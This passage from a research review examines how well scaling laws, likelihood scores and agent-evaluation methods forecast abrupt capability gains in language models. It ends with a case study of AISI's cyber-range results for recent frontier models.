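The new scores had less than half the average error of either alternative, but they were the best predictor on only five of the ten benchmarks. Patel and colleagues call them comparable on the rest, which overstates their performance on ARC Easy and OpenBookQA. The procedure selected a version of top-k accuracy on nine of the benchmarks and never selected cross-entropy loss. Top-k accuracy is all-or-nothing at each token, but its average over many thousands of tokens can change smoothly.

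Calling these results forecasts raises another problem. The fitted curve converts a score on expert solutions into an accuracy, so predicting accuracy at step 1.4 million requires the score at that step. Patel and colleagues appear to have used the score measured at the final checkpoint, since they don't describe extrapolating it over the 18-fold gap. A developer at step 80,000 would have to predict the score first, which would add error. The forecast from compute avoids this problem because a developer knows the planned number of steps in advance.

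In a separate experiment, Patel and colleagues did extrapolate the scores themselves, on the six hard reasoning benchmarks. They fitted a power law to each chosen score over the first 350,000 steps:

score(t) = a − b × t^(−c)

Here t is the training step, and a, b and c are fitted constants. At step 1.3 million, almost four times as far into training, the predictions were off by an average of 3% of each score's range during training. The extrapolation accurately predicts agreement with the expert, but to predict when the jump will happen, a developer would also need to know how much agreement the jump requires. That is as hard to learn in advance as Du and colleagues' loss threshold.

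The selection method makes this gap harder to close because it picks the score that follows the smoothest path, which isn't necessarily the one most closely tied to solving the problem. Patel and colleagues found an average rank correlation of 0.84 between the chosen scores and accuracy on five reasoning benchmarks, but they measured this during OLMo-3-7B's later training as a reasoning model. They say they have not shown that the method can extrapolate accuracy on hard reasoning tasks, and they tested forecasts over time on only one model family.

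### Likelihood of an agent's actions

An agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions, such as running commands, and see the results. Developers already score models on records of successful agent runs. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), a report on an open model from IQuest Research, describes tracking loss in bits per byte on such records during training. *APTBench* (2025) instead turns successful runs into multiple-choice and text-completion questions.

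A model can do well on these records and still fail as an agent. During scoring, every action follows the expert's earlier actions, but in a real run the model has to recover from its own mistakes. Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, object that a likelihood score can't show whether a model explores, tests its changes or tries something else after a failure. They give an untuned model the first few steps of a reference run and let it continue alone.

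They used this method to track a 30-billion-parameter model on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs. The pass rate rose from 10% to 27% during a single stage of training. In that stage, the developers added records of agent runs and quadrupled the length of text the model trained on, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two changes. It does show a limit on any forecast made partway through training, because a curve fitted to earlier checkpoints would contain no information about a later change in the training data.

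### Counting the help an agent needs

Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a different use of experts in 2024, called expert best-of-N. Instead of writing a solution, the expert chooses among the model's own suggestions. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, describe the procedure and test its accuracy:

1. At each step, the model writes N possible continuations, and the evaluator sorts them from most to least probable.
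2. The expert picks the first one that seems to make progress, and the evaluator records its position, i.
3. The evaluator counts this as log₂(i(i + 1)) bits of help.
4. After a successful run, the evaluator converts the total back into an estimated chance that the model would have succeeded alone.

If the expert's choices over k steps were in positions i₁ to i_k, the estimate is:

P(success) ≈ Π 1 / (i_j × (i_j + 1)), for j = 1 to k

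The formula assigns probability 1/(i(i + 1)) to the expert choosing position i. These probabilities (1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on) add up to 1. An event with probability p carries −log₂ p bits of information, which gives the bit count in the third step.

This method is flawed because even the first position counts as one bit, which halves the estimate. If every continuation at a step would have worked, the model needed no help there, and the factor for that step should be 1 instead of 1/2. Ten such steps reduce the estimate to less than one in a thousand, however capable the model is.

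Højmark and colleagues compared the estimates with 100 unaided runs on each of ten tasks, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The expert guided three runs per task and chose from 16 continuations at each step. Four of the tasks show the size of the errors:

| Task | Success rate without help | Expert best-of-N estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Submit 1, then keep doubling it | 96% | 0.4% |
| Calculate quantities of freon | 91% | 0.2% |
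| Solve puzzles in a series of folders | 79% | 0.4% |
| Edit and rerun a small program | 3% | 0.8% |

The method underestimated the success rate on all ten tasks, even though Højmark and colleagues left out guided runs that failed. It also gave the hardest of these four tasks the highest estimate. The doubling task has eight submissions, and halving the estimate for each one gives 1/256, or 0.4%, which is what the method reported. Underestimating a dangerous ability is worse than overestimating it, because it makes a capable model look safe.

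Recalibrating the total wouldn't fix this. Højmark and colleagues point out that adding enough trivial steps to an easy task gives it the same bit count as a hard task without changing its success rate. Still, the number of bits on one fixed task might fall steadily as models improve, with a known minimum of one bit per step. That could be an early signal even if the estimated probabilities were wrong, but Højmark and colleagues didn't compare successive models in this way.

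They also tested the milestone method, which Phuong and colleagues had proposed alongside expert best-of-N. It divides a task into ordered stages, starts the agent at each stage with the earlier ones already complete, and multiplies the stages' success rates to estimate the success rate for the whole task. The estimates were accurate when a run had to pass every milestone to count as a success. When only the final answer mattered, the true success rate fell outside the method's 97.5% confidence interval on seven of the ten tasks, because agents can reach the right answer without passing every milestone.

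Later work has refined these methods but hasn't turned them into forecasts. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates what an evaluator can conclude if an agent fails every milestone test. Suppose a task has four milestones and the agent fails all ten attempts at each. If any failure sends the agent back to the start, the evaluator can be 97.5% confident that the agent has at most a 1% chance of finishing the task within 169 milestone attempts. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same guarantee covers only 10 attempts. Both figures assume that the agent is never more likely to pass a milestone in real use than in the test, which the evaluator can't check from the test results.

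Højmark and colleagues suggested borrowing methods from other sciences for estimating rare events. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) adapts one of these methods to text generation by moving samples toward promising partial outputs while the model is still writing. This could measure very small success rates with less compute than PassUntil, which repeatedly samples from scratch. However, the paper studies responses to a fixed prompt, whereas a long agent run also depends on how its environment responds.

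## How far ahead have forecasts worked?

Researchers have forecast benchmark scores for models with 1,000 times as much training compute as the ones they measured, but those smaller models could already do part of the task. When the smaller models scored at chance, the furthest anyone appears to have forecast on a real benchmark is to models with about 4 times as much compute. Measuring tiny pass rates could in principle extend forecasts much further, as long as the trend doesn't change.

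### What finer resolution could buy

The task scaling law, which Hu and colleagues tested on a 2.4-billion-parameter model, also gives the growth in model size needed to get from one pass rate to another. If a model with N₁ parameters has a pass rate of P₁, the size N₂ at which the pass rate reaches P₂ satisfies:

N₂ / N₁ = (log P₁ / log P₂)^(1/α)

Suppose that α is 0.5 and that the ability counts as having appeared at a pass rate of one half. If developers increase the training text in proportion to model size, compute grows with the square of the size:

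| Pass rate of the small model | Growth in parameters to reach 50% | Growth in compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 44 times | 1,900 times |
| 1 in 100,000 | 276 times | 76,000 times |
| 1 in 10 million | 541 times | 292,000 times |

An evaluation that can detect 1 success in 100,000 instead of 1 in 100 can therefore find the ability in a model about one-sixth the size, trained with 1/39 of the compute, but it needs about 1,000 times as many samples. A further hundredfold improvement in resolution reduces the model size by only another factor of 2 and the compute by another factor of 4.

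The value of 0.5 is an example, but it isn't far from real data. The harder HumanEval question that PassUntil measured implies an α of about 0.4 over its last three models. The bigger assumption is that α stays the same. Suppose a forecaster measures it correctly in models with very low pass rates, and it then changes once the pass rate reaches 1%:

| α above a 1% pass rate | Growth in parameters from 1 in 100,000 to 50% | Growth in compute |
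|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 12,000 times | 150 million times |
| 0.5, as forecast | 276 times | 76,000 times |
| 1 | 42 times | 1,700 times |

In the last row, the ability appears at 1/44 of the forecast compute. None of the forecaster's measurements below 1% could have distinguished the three cases. An earlier measurement gives more warning, but it also leaves more room for the slope to change before the ability appears.

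### Forecasts from models that could already do some of the task

The strongest example is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI registered a forecast of GPT-4's performance on HumanEval before training ended, using only information it had before training began. The smaller models had at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI measured their pass rates and fitted a law much like the one above, with C for training compute and a and k as constants:

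average of −log(pass rate) = a × C^(−k)

OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well the smaller models did on them. The forecast was very close for the third-easiest group, which is the one OpenAI plotted. It says the other groups went almost as well, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems. It didn't publish error figures.

This forecast is impressive, but OpenAI used only problems that every model in the fit had solved at least once, given enough samples, so it didn't quite predict an ability appearing from nothing. GPT-4 scored 67% on HumanEval as a whole. If α were 0.5, a model with a thousandth of the compute needed for a 67% pass rate would still pass about 10% of the time, which an ordinary test would detect.

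The forecast quantity, an average logarithm, also differs from the benchmark score because, like average loss, it gives hard problems much more influence. A developer could forecast it correctly and still be unable to work out the score without knowing how pass rates vary between problems.

OpenAI also reported that accuracy on Hindsight Neglect had fallen as models got larger, but GPT-4 did much better than its predecessors. The task tests whether a model judges a bet by its odds rather than its outcome. Extending the earlier trend would have wrongly predicted a further drop.

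Meta used likelihood more directly. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a two-step forecast for the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 on ARC Challenge:

1. Fit a straight line relating training compute to the log-likelihood of the correct answer, adjusted for length. The models in this fit used between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOPs.
2. Fit an S-shaped curve that converts log-likelihood into accuracy.

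Llama 3 used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, 3,800 times as much as the largest model in the first fit, and the forecast was only slightly too low. But the second fit, used for the conversion to accuracy, also included the older Llama 2 models. The largest of those has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, which takes about 8 × 10²³ FLOPs, so the gap for the second fit was only about 45-fold. Without the Llama 2 models, Meta would have had to guess much of the curve. The paper presents the method as one that works before training starts, but it isn't clear from the paper when Meta made this forecast, and the result is shown for only one benchmark.

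Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, did without larger models from an earlier generation. They trained 16 small models, with four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters and four amounts of text for each size. From these they predicted the scores of two OLMo 2 models, one with 7 billion parameters and 4 trillion training tokens and the other with 13 billion and 5 trillion. The two steps were:

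task loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

accuracy = a / (1 + exp(−k × (task loss − L₀))) + b

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are fitted constants. Task loss is the loss on the correct answer, per byte of text. All 16 small models together used 3.2% as much compute as the 7B target model and 1.3% as much as the 13B target model. The largest small-model run used about 2 × 10²¹ FLOPs, and the two targets used about 80 and 200 times as much.

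The average error over eight benchmarks was about 4 percentage points for both targets. On MMLU, HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa it was under 2 points, but on ARC Challenge the forecasts were about 17% below the true scores. Errors tended to be larger on tasks whose loss fluctuated more between neighbouring checkpoints of the largest small model. A developer can measure those fluctuations before training the large model.

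Bhagia and colleagues also tried an intermediate loss that takes the wrong options into account. With this loss, the relative error for the 7B model on MMLU rose from 1.3% to 18.3%, contrary to what the research on wrong options would suggest. Although wrong options determine accuracy, a measure that includes them can be harder to extrapolate from small models.

The scoring method limits what we can conclude from these results about abrupt gains. Bhagia and colleagues compared the likelihoods of the full answer texts, a format in which small models improve steadily. When models have to choose a letter from options in the prompt, the ability appears only at several billion parameters. The abrupt gain occurs in this second format, which they found harder to extrapolate and left for future work.

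### Forecasts from models at chance

Snell and colleagues tackled the harder problem of forecasting an ability using only models that hadn't yet acquired it. They measured how far different amounts of finetuning moved the point at which a model beats chance, then extrapolated to estimate that point for a model with no finetuning and only a few worked examples in the prompt.

They first describe performance with a flat line that bends upwards at a threshold:

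performance = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

Here L is the pretraining loss, E is the threshold, A is the slope after it and B is the score at chance. The threshold then depends on D, the number of finetuning examples:

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

Snell and colleagues finetuned checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model on different amounts of data and fitted both equations together. They made the forecast by setting D to the number of worked examples in an ordinary prompt, then checked it against the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter models.

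With all the 3B checkpoints, the predicted threshold was within 0.1 nats of the true one on all four benchmarks. The later checkpoints were then removed to test how early the method still worked. The longest successful lead times were 4.3 on MMLU, 3.9 on GSM8K, 2.3 on CoLA (a test of whether sentences are grammatical) and 1.9 on CommonsenseQA.

These results are the most relevant to early warning, but they are weaker than they look. Snell and colleagues knew where the thresholds were, and they counted the earliest forecast that succeeded, even though a forecast from a later checkpoint failed on GSM8K. Three of the GSM8K checkpoints were slightly past the threshold, although they scored under 3%.

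A tolerance of 0.1 nats can also be large compared with the lead time. In a separate experiment on the Llama 2 models, Snell and colleagues equate a 0.15-nat fall in loss with growth from 70 billion to about 325 billion parameters. At that scale, an error of 0.1 nats could correspond to a two- or threefold difference in model size. The factor would be smaller for smaller models like OpenLLaMA, because their loss falls faster, but it could still be a large part of a lead time of 2.

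Snell and colleagues used the three Llama 2 models to predict future performance on APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. These models solved between 0.04% and 0.16% of the problems. The researchers predicted that the ability to solve them would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 billion to 500 billion. Nobody can check this without a larger model trained on the same data, and Meta changed the data for Llama 3.

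The table compares these forecasts with the one by Krajewski and colleagues, who extrapolated benchmark accuracy directly. The compute gap is the target model's compute divided by that of the largest model in the fit. It measures lead time only in the last two rows, where the target is the point at which the ability appears.

| Target | Signal | Compute gap | Error | Made before the result? | Small models at chance? |
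|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 on part of HumanEval | Pass rates from repeated sampling | At least 1,000 | Small, no figure published | Yes | No |
| Llama 3 405B on ARC Challenge | Likelihood of the correct answer | 3,800 for likelihood, about 45 for accuracy | Slightly too low | Not stated | Not the Llama 2 models |
| OLMo 2 7B and 13B on eight benchmarks | Loss on the correct answer | About 80 and 200 | About 4 points | Not stated | Mostly not |
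| Apple's models on 12 benchmarks | Accuracy | Up to 6.7 | 2 points | No | No |
| OpenLLaMA on MMLU and GSM8K | Accuracy after finetuning | 4.3 and 3.9 | Under 0.1 nats | No | Yes, apart from three GSM8K checkpoints |
| OpenLLaMA on CoLA and CommonsenseQA | Accuracy after finetuning | 2.3 and 1.9 | Under 0.1 nats | No | Yes |

The only forecasts made from models that still scored at chance used finetuning rather than the likelihood of the right answer. Finetuning requires training examples for the task. MMLU has no training set, so Snell and colleagues finetuned on the test questions and evaluated on the smaller validation set. They say finetuning may work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills.

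### When the trend doesn't hold

Published forecasts may overstate how well forecasting works, because researchers tend to choose benchmarks with a clear trend. Lourie and colleagues found a simple law in 18 of 46 tasks (39%). On the other 28, performance got worse with scale, changed direction, fluctuated too much, showed no trend, or followed an S-shaped "breakthrough" curve.

Lourie and colleagues got the 39% by classifying the shape of each complete curve. They didn't hide the larger models to test a prediction, so the figure doesn't measure how often forecasts succeed. They also counted S-shaped curves as irregular, although Meta used such curves in its forecasts, as did Bhagia and colleagues. But an S-shaped curve is hard to extrapolate from its flat early part, so counting it as irregular is more reasonable when the goal is early warning.

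Their examples of small changes that altered a trend are harder to get around:

- On CoQA, a question-answering test, models trained on one web dataset seemed to improve faster than models trained on another when the researchers measured loss on web text. When they measured it on computer code, the order reversed.
- On CommonsenseQA, performance changed direction with scale in one study and followed a clean law in another. The studies differed in several ways, including the number of answer options.
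- BoolQ showed no trend in one study, but only because its models covered too narrow a range of losses.

Krajewski and colleagues replied in December 2025 that much of the trouble comes from forecasting in two steps, because an error in the predicted likelihood carries over into the predicted accuracy. They fitted accuracy directly to compute instead. On their own models, the direct law was off by 1.5 percentage points on average, compared with 4.4 and 4.7 for two versions of the two-step method. A more flexible direct formula fitted the small runs better, but its forecasts were slightly worse.

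Bhagia and colleagues had found the opposite, with an average error of over 30 points when they predicted accuracy from model size and data in a single step. This shows that skipping the intermediate step isn't enough to make a forecast accurate, but it doesn't refute the later result, because the two studies used different formulas.

The reply also leaves most of the original worry in place, because Krajewski and colleagues left out runs that scored near chance. They found that accuracy can be predictable once it is clearly rising, but the irregular tasks are mostly a problem when forecasting before then.

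Some forecasts may fail because the small models were badly tuned. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models of 4 million to 34 million parameters and tried to predict the loss of models with up to 268 million. The result depended mostly on how many combinations of training settings, such as the learning rate, they tried at each size. They saw no scaling law with 4 or 16 combinations, a rough one with 64, and an accurate one with 256.

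Small models are more sensitive to these settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A developer who tries only a few combinations will tend to underestimate small models more than large ones, and so may overestimate how fast loss falls with size.

Even with careful tuning, the laws worked only over about a factor of ten in model size. Separate laws fitted to different samples of 128 runs agreed near the data but diverged farther out, because the samples gave very different estimates of the loss that would remain in an infinitely large model. These laws forecast pretraining loss, which is usually easier to forecast than benchmark scores.

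Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, gave up on choosing a formula. They trained a small neural network on 9,504 accuracy curves from 144 training runs. It takes the accuracies from the first 20% of a new run, together with the probabilities the model gives to 256,000 tokens of ordinary text, and predicts accuracy over the rest. The lead time can therefore be at most 5. (Patel and colleagues' forecast for OLMo-3 covered a longer stretch, but appears to have used likelihoods measured at the end.)

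The network's average error was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for S-shaped curves fitted to average loss, even though those curves were given the true future loss. The network also did well on models much larger than any it had learned from. Its 80% ranges contained 77.6% of the results, so its stated uncertainty was about right.

Likelihood contributed little to the improvement over the S-shaped curves. About 90% of that improvement came from learning from past accuracy alone. Individual token probabilities supplied the other 10%, and average likelihood added nothing. On HellaSwag, token probabilities cut the error from 0.9 points to 0.5, but on MMLU only from 2.1 to 2.0.

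These were likelihoods on general text, so likelihoods on expert solutions might do better. The test is also weak evidence about whether the network can predict jumps. Most of the 66 tasks appear to be individual MMLU subjects, and a forecaster can get a low average error by predicting that flat curves will stay flat. Hu, Pan and colleagues don't report how often the network predicted a sudden rise before it happened.

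### From compute to months

A lead time in compute becomes calendar time only with an assumption about how fast training runs grow:

months of warning = 12 × log(lead time) / log(growth in compute per year)

If the largest training runs grew fourfold each year, the 4.3-fold lead on MMLU would equal about 13 months, and the 1.9-fold lead on CommonsenseQA about 6 months. If they grew 2.5-fold each year, the leads would equal about 19 and 8 months.

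The warning time could be much shorter in practice, because each developer's compute grows in jumps. Llama 3 405B used about 45 times as much compute as the largest Llama 2 model. A warning that covers only a factor of 4 in compute would fall within that one jump, so the developer would find out about the ability only when the new model was finished, unless it tested checkpoints during the run. Finetuning the models and checking the results also takes time, and the larger run may have started by then.

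### How post-training shortens the warning

The forecasts so far all track progress during pretraining. Developers now do a great deal of work on models after pretraining, which can bring an ability forward without a larger pretraining run. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training makes the successful attempts more likely. A model that already solves a problem once in a hundred tries therefore produces some successes to reinforce. In the example at the start of this section, raising that pass rate to 50% through pretraining alone would take about 1,900 times as much compute.

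Repeated attempts can have the same effect if a program can check the answers. A model with a 1% pass rate has a 50% chance of at least one success in 69 tries. Krajewski and colleagues found that extra attempts on HumanEval helped more as training compute increased, so adding a fixed amount to the forecast for one attempt won't correctly predict the result of several.

Tools change the task, because a model that can run code only has to write the right instruction for a sum, rather than predict every digit. Longer reasoning breaks a hard prediction into easier ones, so the model may reach the right answer even if that answer had a low likelihood immediately after the question. A developer who tracked only that likelihood would miss the improvement.

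All of this can reduce a lead time to less than 1. Suppose a forecaster expects an ability to appear at 4.3 times the current model's compute, and better post-training then lowers the requirement tenfold. The ability now requires only 0.43 times the current model's compute, so it could appear in that model's next update.

Post-training doesn't always change benchmark scores much. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 did about as well on multiple-choice exam questions before post-training as after it. But Snell and colleagues found that finetuning can move the threshold at which abrupt gains appear. One way to allow for this is to apply the same post-training to the small models used in the forecast.

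But small and large models don't necessarily gain the same amount. Meta added the training problems from GSM8K and MATH to the last stage of pretraining. This raised the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3's GSM8K score by 24.0% and its MATH score by 6.4%, but made almost no difference to the 405-billion-parameter model. A forecast that assumed equal gains would have been too high for the larger model here, though it could be too low for an ability that only the larger model can learn from practice problems.

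Forecasts of cyber ability show how a slope can change. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates the length of cybersecurity tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long they take human experts. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI revised the figure in February 2026 to 4.7 months for the period since reasoning models appeared in late 2024, and that newer models then beat that projection too. Over one year, the two doubling times lead to task lengths that differ by a factor of 2.1.

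The February estimate also assumed a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI has let models use up to 100 million tokens in some simulated attacks, so a forecast based on the smaller limit may not reflect what a model can do with more tokens.

### Did anything give notice of the December 2026 cyber result?

In December 2026, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that both OpenAI models had compromised its hardest simulated company network, without help, in every completed run. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded, so the gain was abrupt when measured by completed attacks. The network was hardened and had no deliberately planted way in, but it had no active defenders, the models' safeguards were off, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start.

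AISI had already seen something similar on an easier network, The Last Ones, where an attack has 32 steps. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. The change was much smaller when AISI counted the steps completed. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, never finished an attack but completed 16 steps on average, compared with 22 for Mythos Preview.

Step counts give better warning than a completion rate that stays at zero, but they are hard to convert into a completion rate. If every step were equally hard and any failure ended the attempt, an average of 16 steps would imply that Opus 4.6 finishes about 22% of the time, and an average of 22 would imply 46% for Mythos Preview. They actually finished 0 and 3 out of 10 attempts, respectively. With so few attempts, luck could explain some of the difference, but the later steps were probably also harder.

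Progress after that was quick. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish the attack. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10 attempts and also solved an industrial control network that no earlier model had solved. AISI calls the Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 results "jumps".

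Graded tests also showed that GPT-5.6 Sol had more ability than its record on the hardest network suggested. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from a company that tests AI models for security risks, was public by early September 2026 and compares the two OpenAI models:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| CyScenarioBench, full attack sequences | 27% | 59% |
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
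| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |

These tests would have given some warning, because GPT-5.6 Sol had partial success at long attacks and at finding flaws in real systems. But a forecaster can't tell from a score of 27% how much better the next model will be, and two models aren't enough to fit a trend. The elite row, like GPT-5.6 Sol's zero on AISI's network, gives a forecaster nothing to extrapolate.

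OpenAI gave a more specific warning by early August 2026, before it released GPT-6 Astra. It said it couldn't rule out that the model had reached OpenAI's "Critical" level for cyber ability. A model can reach that level by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal, which is close to what AISI later observed. The public warning came almost four months before AISI's result.

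But OpenAI based that warning on tests of Astra itself, so the lead in compute was a factor of 1, meaning no lead. The warning gave people time to prepare for a model that already existed. Forecasting the jump from earlier models would have required graded scores from several of them on the same network, and a tested way to convert those scores into a probability of completing the whole attack. Nobody appears to have published such a forecast.
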